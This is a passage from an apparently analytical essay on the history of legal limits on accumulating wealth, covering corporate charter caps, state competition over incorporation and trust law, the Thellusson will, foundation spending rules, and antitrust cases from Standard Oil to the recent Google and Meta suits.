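A limit of this kind could stop a company from reinvesting. One charter in Kilty's *The Laws of Maryland from the End of the Year 1799* capped a company's total property at $100,000. If the company had started with $50,000, earned 10 percent a year and kept all its profits, it would have reached the cap in a little over seven years. It would then have had to pay out its profits or ask the legislature for permission to grow. Maryland raised this company's cap to $300,000 in 1813, enough for less than twelve more years of growth at the same rate. Caps rose elsewhere too, and by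 1831 a manufacturing charter in the Maine State Legislature's collection allowed $1 million of property.

Limits on a company's lifespan could be just as effective. The economic historians Sylla and Wright report that the largest American corporation in 1812 was the Bank of the United States, which was already closing because Congress had refused to renew its charter the year before. Congress chartered an even larger bank in 1816, and President Andrew Jackson blocked the renewal of its charter in the 1830s. The government did not have to seize anything in either case, because it could let the charter run out. The first bank paid its debts and divided what remained among its shareholders. The second bank carried on under a charter from Pennsylvania until it failed in 1841, and its private shareholders lost their investment. A time limit set by one government could therefore fail to close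 a company if another government chartered it.

Courts enforced charter limits by treating acts beyond a company's powers, known as *ultra vires* acts, as void. For example, the Central Transportation Company, which supplied railroad sleeping cars, leased its whole business to its rival Pullman for 99 years at $264,000 a year. After Pullman stopped paying, the US Supreme Court ruled in 1891 that Central's charter had never given it the power to make such a lease, so Central could not collect the rent. A state could also sue to dissolve a company that exceeded its charter. But private lawsuits enforced the limits erratically, since a company could ignore its charter for years if everyone it dealt with was satisfied.

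Legislatures could not always tighten a charter after granting it. *Personality, Privacy, Immortality*, a study of the roots of American corporate law, describes an older view of corporations as branches or franchises of the government that created them. In 1819, however, the Supreme Court ruled that Dartmouth College's charter was a contract that New Hampshire could not rewrite without the college's consent. States responded by reserving the right to change the charters they granted. New York's legislature, for example, could at any time "alter, modify or repeal" the law printed just before its *An Act to incorporate a second Company* (1831), which created a waterworks in Albany.

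These limits applied to companies, not their owners. A rich merchant could own shares in many companies, each below its own cap, and use the dividends to buy shares in another. But this reinvestment depended on a person, who might spend the money instead and would eventually die.

### Opening the corporation to everyone

Because legislators granted corporate charters, businesses bribed them to get charters or to keep competitors from getting one. The economic historian John Wallis notes that Americans at the time also feared politicians would hand out charters to build support for their own faction. Reformers, many of them Jacksonian Democrats, proposed general incorporation, under which anyone who met the law's conditions could form a corporation by filing a certificate.

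New York passed a general incorporation law for manufacturers in 1811, when trade restrictions had cut off many imports. Hilt (2017) explains in *Corporation Law and the Shift toward Open Access* that the law kept most of the limits the state had written into special charters. It listed the industries that companies could enter, capped their capital at $100,000 and limited their duration to twenty years. Directors had to own shares and live in the state. According to Seavoy (1972), New York passed the law as a temporary measure and removed its expiration date in 1821.

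By 1860, 27 of the 32 states and organized territories had a general incorporation law for manufacturers. Twenty of these laws limited how long a corporation could last, eleven capped its capital and three listed the permitted industries. Companies that wanted to exceed the cap usually had to ask for a special charter, so legislators kept some control over the largest firms. But the time limits averaged 39.5 years, long enough for a company that earned 10 percent a year and reinvested everything to grow more than fortyfold.

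Hostility to corporate privilege could lead to opposite laws. Jacksonian Democrats controlled the legislatures of Iowa and Wisconsin in the late 1840s. Iowa let even a single person incorporate, set no limit on capital and left the company's management entirely to its founders. Hilt thinks the legislators wanted so many corporations that incorporation would no longer be a privilege. Wisconsin made shareholders liable for all their company's debts and gave each shareholder one vote, however many shares they owned. It abandoned both rules in 1858.

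Some general incorporation laws still restricted who could form a corporation. Georgia's law covered only free white citizens, Maryland barred free Black people from forming corporations, and Mississippi's governor could reject any application.

Even before the reform, legislatures did not necessarily control corporations tightly. The historians Lamoreaux and Novak warn that political arguments about corporations often rest on historical claims that are "at best outdated". Hilt's figures show how weak the control could be. By 1840, the states that still had no general law in 1860 had granted more than twice as many special charters per person as the other states. Most were small states near large ones, and Hilt suggests they may have feared that entrepreneurs would take their businesses across the border.

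Still, general incorporation changed what a majority could do. Many states amended their constitutions to forbid special charters. This removed an opportunity for corruption, but legislators could no longer refuse a charter to a particular company or set terms for it alone. Any limit now had to apply to a whole class of companies, all of which had a reason to oppose it.

### New Jersey and Delaware

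Before the Civil War, corporations couldn't easily operate in states that had not chartered them, and large railroads often incorporated in every state they crossed. By the end of the century, a company could incorporate in one state and do most of its business in others, so its founders could choose the state with the fewest limits.

From 1888 onward, New Jersey passed laws allowing its corporations to own shares in other corporations, and a general revision in 1896 removed most of the remaining limits. These changes were especially useful to the industrial trusts, which other states were trying to break up.

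| | New York, 1811 | New Jersey, 1896 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Making listed products | Almost any lawful business |
| Maximum capital | $100,000 | None |
| Lifespan | 20 years | Unlimited |
| Shares in other companies | No power granted | Allowed |

A holding company, which mainly owns shares in other companies, lets an owner control more capital than they own. Suppose an operating company is worth $100 million and has no debt. A holding company can control it with 51 percent of the shares, worth $51 million. Someone who owns 51 percent of the holding company then controls both with about $26 million. Adding another holding company on top reduces that to about $13 million.

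The change mattered even more for reinvestment, because a company that had run out of uses for its profits in its own industry could now buy companies in other industries, and could keep doing so indefinitely. It no longer had to pay those profits out to mortal shareholders before anyone could reinvest them.

New Jersey charged corporations a filing fee and a yearly tax based on their capital. The revenue was large for a small state, and in 1905 its governor boasted that none of the state's income came directly from its people. Corporations based mostly elsewhere helped pay for New Jersey's schools, prisons and asylums. Its voters got the public services that a human-centered majority wants by giving up charter limits that would have protected people across the country.

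Competition over corporate law can be harder to stop than tax competition, because a company can change its legal home without moving any machines or employees. A state that kept its limits lost incorporation fees, while the same large companies still did business there. *The statutory foundations of corporate capitalism, 1865-1900*, a dissertation on state law in this period, argues that a federal system designed to protect individuals' power therefore "paradoxically contributed" to concentrating it in corporations.

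New Jersey tried to change course in 1913. Woodrow Wilson, the outgoing governor and president-elect, persuaded the legislature to pass seven laws against monopolies, one of which banned most new holding companies. Delaware had copied much of New Jersey's earlier law in 1899, and companies began incorporating there instead. New Jersey had repealed most of the restrictions by 1920, but it never regained its lead in incorporations.

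Justice Louis Brandeis gave the classic account of this history in 1933, in his dissent in *Liggett v. Lee*. Florida's license tax on chain stores rose with the number of stores and was higher for chains that operated in more than one county. The Supreme Court struck down the increase for multi-county chains. Brandeis argued that because a state could withhold the privilege of doing business as a corporation, it could also make large corporations pay more for that privilege.

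Brandeis argued that states had long limited corporations because people feared monopoly, the subjection of workers to capital, and the wealth a corporation could absorb because it never dies. In his account, legislators dropped the limits because they concluded that local limits were futile once companies could get a charter from a more lenient state, not because these fears had faded. He called the competition among states a race "not of diligence, but of laxity". He noted that about 200 corporations outside banking by then controlled roughly a quarter of the nation's wealth.

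### Whether competition improved the law

In 1974 the legal scholar William Cary revived Brandeis's argument but applied it to shareholders, accusing Delaware of leading a "race for the bottom" by letting managers take advantage of them.

Ralph Winter argued in 1977 that if Delaware's law let managers enrich themselves at shareholders' expense, investors would notice and pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would find it harder to raise money, and a competitor could buy them cheaply and replace the managers. Managers who wanted to keep their jobs would therefore choose a state whose law made shares more valuable. In 1985, Roberta Romano found that share prices tended to rise around the time companies changed their state of incorporation, which supports Winter. The evidence isn't conclusive, because companies often move when they are planning something else that investors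 like, such as a series of acquisitions. Critics also point out that managers usually propose the move and may prefer a state that protects them from takeovers.

Romano also explained why a small state could win the competition. Delaware depends so heavily on incorporation fees that companies can trust it not to pass laws that hurt them. Hilt suggests that small states such as Rhode Island may have offered corporations the same reassurance when granting special charters.

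The two sides disagree about whether competition between states serves shareholders or managers, but neither asks whether it serves people who want to limit what both can accumulate. If Winter and Romano are right that it serves shareholders, a cap on a company's size or lifespan is less likely to survive. Such a cap usually makes the company's shares less valuable, so the better competition works for investors, the sooner it will remove the cap. By Romano's reasoning, companies should also prefer a state whose voters would lose the most by restricting them.

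### What charters allow now

States still compete, though mostly over how easily shareholders can sue the people in control. In January 2024, a Delaware judge canceled Elon Musk's Tesla pay package, worth about $56 billion. Musk moved the legal homes of SpaceX and Tesla to Texas that year, and other companies considered leaving Delaware.

Delaware amended its law in March 2025. Approval by either independent directors or the other shareholders now protects most deals between a company and its controlling shareholder from challenge. The amendment also narrowed who counts as a controlling shareholder and which company records investors can demand to see. Two months later, Texas allowed listed companies to block certain lawsuits by shareholders who own less than 3 percent of the shares. Nevada also strengthened its protection of controlling shareholders that spring. Delaware's supreme court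 restored Musk's pay in December 2025, nine months after the amendment.

Companies now also have great freedom in how they distribute votes, but some early laws deliberately weakened large shareholders. Hilt describes an Ohio law of 1812 that gave shareholders one vote for each of their first ten shares, half a vote for each of the next ten and a fifth of a vote for each share beyond that. The owner of 100 shares therefore had 31 votes.

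The AI company Anthropic has gone much further in the opposite direction. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the company's October 2026 filing for its first public share sale creates five classes of common stock and offers the public only one. A trust whose trustees may not directly hold company stock elects most of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. They can give away their other shares without losing that vote, and each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Their control ends if the holding company has fewer than three of them left in it for 90 days.

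The Chinese business outlet Yicai's *效仿马斯克？Anthropic拟在IPO前为创始人锁定控制权* (2026) reports that outside investment had reduced Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's stake to about 2 percent, and that Musk holds about 85 percent of the votes in SpaceX with about 42 percent of the equity. Voting arrangements like SpaceX's let a few people keep a fortune much larger than their own invested, even if most shareholders would prefer to receive dividends and spend them.

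Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must weigh shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A charter can still restrict what a company is for, but Anthropic's founders chose its purpose, whereas the Massachusetts legislature set the Dorchester company's.

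### Withdrawing the power to spend on politics

In 2026, Hawaii and Montana tried to take back corporations' power to spend money on politics. The US Supreme Court had ruled in *Citizens United* (2010) that the First Amendment protects corporations' right to spend independently on elections. Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, proposed a way around the ruling. He argues that corporations have only the powers states give them, and that no court has said a state must give them the power to spend on politics.

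Hawaii's legislature adopted this approach in Act 11, which the governor signed on May 14, 2026. According to *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026), the law covers corporations, partnerships, nonprofits and similar entities, but exempts genuine news and commentary. It also applies to out-of-state companies doing business in Hawaii, so a company couldn't avoid it by incorporating in Delaware. Companies could avoid New Jersey's 1913 restrictions that way, because those restrictions depended on where a company had its charter.

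Montana voters approved a similar measure, Initiative 194, on November 3 by 65 to 34 percent. Donald Trump had won the state by nearly 20 points two years earlier (Political Wire, *Montana Tests a Novel Way Around Citizens United*, 2026), so support extended well beyond the left.

Opponents sued in federal court that same night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press declared that the initiative had passed (Mabie, 2026, *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge*). The plaintiffs include the state Republican Party, which is not itself a corporation (Winger, 2026, *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative*). The party objects because it relies on corporate money to support its candidates.

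Montana's attorney general then announced that his office would not defend the measure (Ambarian 2026, *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court*). The group behind the initiative has asked to defend it in his place (O'Brien 2026, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*). Unless a court blocks it, the law will take effect on January 1, 2027.

Hawaii's law would take effect six months later, but it faces two lawsuits. A local think tank filed the first in June. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, filed the second in September. The Chamber argues in *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026) that the law bans speech the Supreme Court has repeatedly protected. By mid-November, the judge handling both cases had not decided whether to suspend the law. The governor is replacing the attorney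 general who has been defending it. In *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?* (2026), Fukumoto urges state senators to ask the nominee where he stands before they confirm him.

The main legal objection is that a state can't avoid the First Amendment by renaming a right. Reason's *Hawaii's end run around ‘Citizens United’ faces a First Amendment roadblock* (2026) describes the law as reclassifying political speech as a power that the state can revoke. *Citizens United* seems to support this objection, because the majority wrote that a state can't require corporations to give up free speech in return for the advantages of incorporation. Two years later, the Court struck down a Montana ban on corporate political spending that had stood since 1912. Moore's distinction between forbidding an act and never granting the power to do it is new. He thinks the current Montana case could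 reach the Supreme Court.

If the courts accept that distinction, states could regain some of the control they had when legislatures wrote charters one by one. Mabie reports that leaders from dozens of other states have asked Moore's organization about similar measures. But the two laws restrict companies, not their owners. A billionaire could still take a dividend, pay the tax on it and spend the rest on the same election.

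## Limits on trusts and institutions that accumulate forever

A person who reinvests everything eventually dies, and the heirs may divide the fortune or spend it. A religious house, a foundation or a trust can last indefinitely and keep its fortune intact. Since the Middle Ages, lawmakers have tried to limit what such owners may acquire, how long they may last and how long they may keep adding income to capital.

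### Land given to the church

The church was the most important undying owner in medieval England. Families sold land, divided it or died out, but monasteries received gifts of land and seldom gave any up. If other landowners gave the church 0.2 percent of their land each year and it never sold any, it would own a third of the country after two centuries.

These gifts also cost the king and the great lords money. When a landholder died, the lord above him could charge the heir for taking over the land. If the heir was a child, the lord could keep the land's profits for years, and if there was no heir, the lord got the land back. A monastery never died, so these payments stopped once it owned the land. Lawyers called this kind of ownership mortmain, or "dead hand". Some landholders exploited it by giving their land to a monastery and renting it back free of the old dues.

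In 1279, Edward I barred religious bodies from acquiring land. Fordham's *Statute of Mortmain, 1279* describes the target as "immortal institutions". If a monastery acquired land anyway, the land's immediate lord could seize it. If he didn't act in time, the right passed to the next lord up, and eventually to the king. A statute of 1290 stopped landholders from granting land while remaining the recipient's lord, as they had often done with monasteries.

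Religious houses soon found ways around the ban. According to the 1797 Encyclopaedia Britannica, a monastery would sue a landholder who secretly wanted to give it land, claiming to have owned the land all along. The landholder offered no defense, and the court awarded the land to the monastery. A statute of 1285 required juries to check whether such claims were genuine. Donors then gave land to nominees, who legally owned it but passed the income to the monastery. According to the 1810 edition, a statute under Richard II closed this route by requiring a royal license.

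Kings could license gifts of land to the church, and they came to use the licenses to raise money, so the limit on accumulation became more like a tax. Monasteries kept most of what they had acquired until Henry VIII seized their land in the 1530s.

Donors had used nominees to get around a limit on property ownership by monasteries. The nominee arrangement outlived the monasteries and developed into the modern trust, in which trustees own property and manage it for other people according to the founder's instructions. Like a monastery, a trust can hold property indefinitely.

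### How long a trust could last

English judges began to limit the life of family trusts in a 1682 case. Under what became the rule against perpetuities, a gift through a trust is void if there is any chance that its recipient will still be uncertain more than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the trust began.

For example, a woman may leave a fund to her son's children, to be theirs when they turn 21. Her son is alive when she dies, so all his children will reach that age within about 21 years of his death. If her will says 30 instead, the gift is void, because her son might have another child and die a year later. That child would not turn 30 until 29 years after the son's death. Under the original rule, a judge had to strike down the gift even if the son was 80 and unlikely to have more children.

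The rule let a trust grow but ensured that living people would eventually control the money and could spend it. Founders could delay this for a long time. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, describe a device popular with law professors, in which the founder picks a dozen healthy babies from long-lived families and ties the trust's duration to their lives. The trust could then last about a century. In that time, a fund that earned 5 percent a year and reinvested everything would grow more than 130-fold.

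### Peter Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant banker who also owned Caribbean sugar plantations, died in 1797 and left about £800,000. The Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010) reports that he gave his widow a little over £2,000 a year and his six children modest sums, and put the remaining £600,000 or so into a trust.

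Thellusson's trustees had to reinvest all the income in land for as long as any of his sons, grandsons or grandsons' children born or conceived before he died were still alive. Nine people met that description, including twins still in the womb. After the last of them died, the eldest male descendant of each of his three sons would receive a third of the estate. Nobody alive when Thellusson died could receive a share of the accumulated fund.

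The trust's potential growth through compound interest caused alarm. The lowest estimate in the court report was more than £19 million after seventy years at 5 percent.

Thellusson's family went to court nine months after his death because they would inherit the money if the trust failed. In April 1799 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Loughborough, called the will unkind but upheld it, and the House of Lords upheld the decision in 1805. The rule against perpetuities allowed an owner to postpone a gift for the lifetimes of people already alive, and the law also let the owner order trustees to save the income in the meantime.

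Within months of his ruling, and without waiting for the appeal, Loughborough introduced a bill in Parliament to prevent such wills. He said several lawyers already had instructions to write similar ones. Another supporter, Lord Hawkesbury, warned that too much property in one person's hands could endanger the state. The bill passed by 50 votes to 3 and became the Accumulations Act in July 1800. A founder could now order trustees to accumulate income only during the founder's life, for 21 years after the founder's death, or while certain beneficiaries were children. After that, the income had to go to someone who could spend it.

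The act didn't apply to people who had already died, so Thellusson's trust continued until his last surviving grandson died in 1856. By 1859 the estate was worth just over £500,000, less than when the trust began.

Lawsuits over the will lasted about sixty years, produced more than 950 court orders and cost about £150,000. But legal costs can't explain the whole shortfall. The return was also lower than the forecasters had assumed. Lord Brougham, the Lord Chancellor, said in 1831 that the estate had brought in nearly £20,000 a year when Thellusson died, which is about 3.3 percent of £600,000. If the trustees had reinvested everything at that rate, the estate would have reached about £4 million by 1856. Paying all the legal costs on the first day would have reduced that sum by only about £1 million. The rest of the shortfall must have come from other expenses or poor investments.

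The case is encouraging for anyone who wants to cap accumulation early. Parliament acted within three years, based on a calculation, long before anyone could know whether the fortune would really grow. But it did not apply the new limit to the trust that had caused the alarm. Its vote is also weak evidence of what an elected majority would do, because this was a parliament of landowners, many of whom disliked the idea of bankers buying up the countryside.

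The trust failed to grow because its heirs quarrelled, the courts were slow and the lawyers were expensive, so its failure offers limited reassurance about other funds. A fund with low management costs and no lawsuits could have become several times larger. The act's 21-year limit would also restrain growth much less if returns rose. A fund that reinvests everything nearly triples in 21 years at 5 percent, but at 30 percent it grows almost 250-fold, far more than the roughly thirtyfold growth in the forecast that alarmed Parliament.

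### Why American states repealed the rule

American lawyers came to dislike the rule against perpetuities because it voided harmless gifts over events that were never going to happen. From the 1950s many states softened it, for instance by letting courts wait to see what happened, but by the mid-1980s only Idaho, Wisconsin and South Dakota had abolished it.

A federal tax law led other states to follow South Dakota in letting trusts last forever. Rich families had been avoiding estate tax by leaving property in trust to their children for life and then to their grandchildren for life. The children never owned the property, so the government couldn't tax it when they died. Congress closed this loophole in 1986 with a tax on transfers that skip a generation, but it exempted the first $1 million each person gave and set no time limit on the exemption. A trust that stayed within the exemption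 could escape these taxes for as long as state law let it last.

Sitkoff and Schanzenbach quote one lawyer's calculation of what a trust's tax exemption could be worth, though they doubt the lawyer's assumptions. If $1 million grew at 5 percent a year, it would reach about $131 million after a century in an exempt trust, but only about $10 million if the family had to pay a 47 percent tax every 25 years.

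Delaware repealed the rule against perpetuities for trusts in 1995, and the official summary of its bill mentioned the advantage that South Dakota and other states had gained. By the end of 2004, twenty states allowed perpetual trusts. Nonprofit Quarterly, summarizing a 2022 report by the Institute for Policy Studies, lists more than thirty states that allow trusts to last forever or for centuries.

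Sitkoff and Schanzenbach estimated how much money had moved by using the annual reports that banks and trust companies file with federal regulators. They compared how trust assets changed in each state after it repealed the rule with how they changed over the same years in states that kept it. Between 1985 and 2003, repeal added an average of about $6 billion to a state's trust assets. Across the seventeen states that repealed the rule in that period, this comes to roughly $100 billion, or a tenth of all the trust assets in the reports. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $11 billion to $200 billion. It also leaves out trustees that aren't federally regulated banks, which is one reason a writer on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy considers it too low.

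Repeal measurably attracted trust business only in states that didn't tax the income of trusts from elsewhere, so a state had to give up the obvious source of revenue to get the business. The main winners were local banks and lawyers, who had lobbied for repeal and earned the fees. By contrast, when New Jersey loosened its corporate law, its voters got schools and prisons in return.

The $100 billion moved from one place to another, so it doesn't show how much faster anyone's fortune grew. It also doesn't show that many people wanted to tie up their wealth forever. Before 1986, perpetual trusts had no special tax advantage, and the three states that allowed them attracted no unusual amount of trust money. The total held in American trusts rose from $678 billion in 1990 to $5.6 trillion in 2021, according to Nonprofit Quarterly, but that is about 7 percent a year, which ordinary investment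 returns could explain.

Federal law still gives trusts a reason to pay out their income by taxing income they keep at higher rates than most individuals pay. Congress could also set a national time limit on trusts, as the Institute for Policy Studies recommends. This would end the competition between states, though some founders might then set up trusts abroad. Money also comes in from abroad at present, and Kraning's *Trust the Process* describes South Dakota as a tax haven within the United States that attracts foreign elites as well as American billionaires.

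England loosened its rules with the Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009, which lets new trusts last for 125 years and add income to capital throughout. A fund earning 5 percent a year could grow about 445-fold in that time. Charities, which can last forever, may generally accumulate income for only 21 years.

The act of 1800 was a response to the fear that trusts would build up vast estates with political power. The Scottish Law Commission argued in 2010 that this fear no longer justified a limit on accumulation. It was more concerned that founders could bind later generations, and it suggested letting courts alter a long-running trust when circumstances had changed. Its argument against a limit would be harder to defend in an economy where capital could grow quickly without workers.

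### Making owners spend

A government can also let an institution last forever but require it to spend. US foundations must spend 5 percent of their assets each year. Whether that is enough to stop their share of wealth from rising depends on the return on capital. The table assumes, as before, that other owners earn the same return and save half of it.

| Yearly return | Foundation's growth after spending 5% | Other owners' growth | Spending that would hold the share steady |
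|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 30% | 25% | 15% | 15% |

At today's returns, the payout rule for foundations can be stricter than a cap requires. If returns rise above 10 percent, as they may after full automation, the rule is too weak. Trammell and Patel note that foundations can already get around much of it. Congress could instead require foundations to spend half of what they earn, though those earnings would be as hard to measure as they would be for a tax on returns.

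Trammell and Patel's spending minimum for rich individuals could apply each year, or over a lifetime through a limit on inheritances. They think such a rule might be easier to pass because nobody has to call it a tax. But they concede some owners would try to "spend" on things close to investment, such as research. A reinvestor could meet the requirement by funding a laboratory whose discoveries raise the value of their own companies.

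They also suggest that people with little wealth might need the opposite rule, a maximum on spending. Once wages no longer provided an income, anyone who used up their savings would leave themselves and their descendants with nothing to live on.

A spending requirement slows the growth of a fortune as much as a tax of the same size, but the owner decides how to spend the money. A foundation might pay for a hospital, or for a think tank that campaigns against taxes on capital. A human-centered majority that cared about schools and nurses would get more of what it wanted from the tax.

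### Binding heirs to reinvest

Trammell and Patel argue that in a fully automated economy, overspending by heirs would be the only natural check left on a family fortune. It would also be a disaster for the family, since neither the heirs nor their children could rebuild the fortune by working. Founders would therefore have more reason to stop their heirs from spending, and cautious heirs might welcome the restriction.

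As Trammell and Patel suggest, an AI trustee could make such a restriction much more reliable. Human trustees retire, charge fees and may sympathize with a beneficiary who wants the money now. An AI system could follow a founder's instructions for centuries and could cheaply do much of the legal and investment work that was so expensive for Thellusson's trust. Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of income to go to families and foundations that bind themselves this way.

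But a trust depends on courts to enforce it, and a legislature can set a date after which courts will stop doing so. Trammell and Patel note that one or two centuries ago most Western countries abolished the fee tail, an older way of keeping land in a family by restricting what each heir could do with it.

A time limit on trusts alone probably wouldn't be enough. A founder could have an AI system run a company under the same instructions as a trust, and companies can already last forever and own shares in almost any business. Medieval donors used nominees when they could no longer give land to monasteries directly. To prevent similar workarounds, a legislature would have to limit every arrangement in which no living person has the power to spend the money.

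## Antitrust and direct regulation of large firms

Charter limits and trust rules restrict particular legal forms, so owners can often avoid them by choosing another form. Antitrust law and direct regulation apply to what a business does, regardless of its charter or origin.

### What antitrust forbids

The Sherman Act of 1890 bars American companies from agreeing with competitors to fix prices and from using unfair methods to gain or keep a monopoly. The Clayton Act of 1914 bars mergers that are likely to reduce competition substantially. Both laws target market power, a company's ability to keep prices above the level competition would allow.

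A company that wins a whole market by making a better product breaks neither law. Google relies on this principle in its current appeal, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

An owner can also become extremely rich without market power. Suppose an economy has 100 industries of equal size, each with ten equal competitors. A reinvestor who buys one company in every industry owns 10 percent of all business capital and has no monopoly anywhere. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, US agencies presume harm when a merged company has more than 30 percent of a market, or when a merger makes an already concentrated market much more concentrated. The reinvestor could merge three of the ten companies in every industry, and own 30 percent of all business capital, without triggering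 either presumption.

Some economists would extend antitrust to investors who own large stakes in several competitors, because companies that share a large investor have less reason to undercut each other. Eric Posner, Fiona Scott Morton and Glen Weyl proposed in 2017 that big investment funds should hold a large stake in only one company per concentrated industry. The rule would still let a reinvestor buy a company in every industry.

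Antitrust can still slow a reinvestor whose returns come partly from monopoly. In the earlier example, a large fund that earned 7 percent grew 4.5 percentage points faster than small savers who earned 5 percent. If the fund's extra return came entirely from monopoly pricing and the government ended it, the gap would shrink to 2.5 points. The rest exists because the fund saves more, which is legal.

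### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil once had as much as 90 percent of American capacity for refining crude oil into kerosene. It got secret discounts from railroads and bought smaller refiners as they neared bankruptcy, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil Company v. United States (1911)*. When an Ohio court ordered the group to dissolve, it pretended to comply by selling 64 of its companies to 20 others that it kept, according to the ABA Journal's *May 15, 1911 Supreme Court orders Standard Oil breakup*. It later reorganized under a holding company in New Jersey, which had loosened its law to attract corporations.

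The federal government sued Standard Oil in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split the company into 34. Every shareholder received a proportional stake in each new company. Rockefeller had owned about a quarter of Standard Oil, so he now owned about a quarter of each new company.

Rockefeller's wealth tripled after the breakup of Standard Oil, according to the Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil*. The breakup probably didn't cause all of this increase. Americans were buying cars, which raised the demand for gasoline, and investors could now see how profitable the separate companies were. But the breakup took nothing from him, and it didn't stop him from reinvesting his dividends.

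Oil discoveries in Texas and new competitors had already reduced Standard Oil's share of the refining market to below 70 percent by 1911. Rockefeller's fortune kept growing anyway, since a smaller share of a much larger market can be worth more. A breakup can lower an owner's share of total wealth only if it also takes away the owner's stock, as the American occupation authorities did when they dissolved Japan's family conglomerates after 1945.

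### The 1935 law against utility pyramids

A legislature can also limit a company's size or structure without asking whether the company has harmed competition. Congress did this to gas and electricity companies in 1935. In 1932, eight holding companies controlled almost three quarters of the privately owned electricity industry. Many used pyramids, in which one holding company controls another. One of the largest pyramids, built by Samuel Insull, collapsed that year and ruined many small investors.

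The Public Utility Holding Company Act applied to any company that controlled 10 percent of a utility's voting stock, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump*. These companies had to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which could confine each to a single region. They also had to sell most unrelated businesses, and a utility could have no more than two layers of holding companies above it. According to Karst's *Public Utility Holding Company Act 49 Stat. 803 (1935)*, the SEC could dissolve a company that had not shown within five years that it served an efficient local function, under a provision that opponents called the "death sentence".

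The industry fought the bill. The Senate passed it narrowly, and the House twice voted down the "death sentence" provision by wide margins, according to the encyclopedia entry *Public Utilities Holding Company Act*. Congress received thousands of telegrams opposing the provision, and a Senate investigation found that utilities had paid for many of them. The final compromise softened the provision but left the SEC most of its power.

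Enforcing the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 took about twenty years. Utility officials announced a court challenge 17 days after the act passed. The government chose to defend a harmless clause first, and the SEC waited until 1940 to ask companies for breakup plans, according to Time magazine. The Supreme Court upheld the breakup provisions in 1946. By 1958, the number of registered holding companies had fallen from 216 to 18.

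Some owners tried to escape regulation by giving up control on paper. Byllesby & Co., an investment firm, moved its shares in the utility company Standard Gas into a trust run by three of its own longtime officers. The next day it asked the SEC to rule that it no longer controlled Standard Gas. The SEC refused and gave the firm 60 days to sell or register, Time reported.

The act did not confiscate wealth either. Most investors in the holding-company pyramids received shares in the underlying utilities or money from their sale. But the people at the top lost control of capital that belonged mostly to others, and a registered holding company was no longer free to reinvest its profits in any industry. This was an achievement for a majority that fears the power of large fortunes more than their size.

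The SEC itself proposed repealing the act in June 1995, according to Moeller's *Requiem for the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* (1996), and Congress repealed it in 2005. The repeal removed a limit on Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, a reinvestor that has paid only one dividend since he took control in 1965. When Berkshire bought about three quarters of the utility company MidAmerican Energy in 2000, it kept its share of the votes just under 10 percent to stay outside the act. After the repeal took effect in February 2006, Berkshire took voting control of MidAmerican, which the next month bought PacifiCorp, a utility serving six western states, for $5.1 billion.

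### Proposals to break up whole industries

In 1972, Senator Philip Hart proposed breaking up companies across the economy without proof of misconduct. His Industrial Reorganization bill would have presumed that a company had monopoly power if four or fewer companies made at least half of an industry's sales, if the company earned more than 15 percent a year after tax on its owners' capital for five years in a row, or if competitors had not really competed on price for three years. A special court could then have split the company up, unless the company showed that its power came from valid patents or that a breakup would lose substantial economies of scale.

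The economist Harold Demsetz argued that large companies in concentrated industries might be profitable because they were more efficient, in which case breaking them up would raise costs. Congress never voted on Hart's bill.

The 15 percent test in Hart's bill would cover almost every company in an economy where capital earned 30 percent a year. But a breakup under the bill would have left shareholders with stakes in all the pieces, as the breakup of Standard Oil left Rockefeller. To cap a reinvestor's wealth, Congress would have had to limit how many of the pieces one person could own.

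### The cases against Google and Meta

The US government has recently asked courts to break up two of the largest technology companies and has failed each time.

| Case | Lawsuit filed | Ruling on monopoly | Breakup the government wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, search | October 2020 | Illegal monopoly, August 2024 | Sale of the Chrome browser | Judge refused, September 2025 |
| Google, advertising | January 2023 | Illegal monopoly, April 2025 | Sale of its ad exchange and the software publishers use to sell ads | Judge refused, September 2026 |
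| Meta | December 2020 | No monopoly, November 2025 | Sale of Instagram and WhatsApp | Judge dismissed the case |

In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had protected its monopoly by paying other companies to make it the default search engine. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022, according to *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026). Mehta restricted exclusive deals but let Google keep paying for default placement. He reasoned that banning the payments would hurt the companies that receive them and that AI was already threatening Google's position. Vaheesan, whose organization filed briefs supporting the government, finds both reasons weak.

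In the advertising case, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had forced news sites and other publishers to use its software to get access to its ad exchange. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) reports that the Justice Department and 17 states argued that Google could keep exploiting its control of both unless it sold them. Brinkema instead ordered Google to change its conduct, calling a forced sale "neither realistic nor needed" (TechSpot, *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*).

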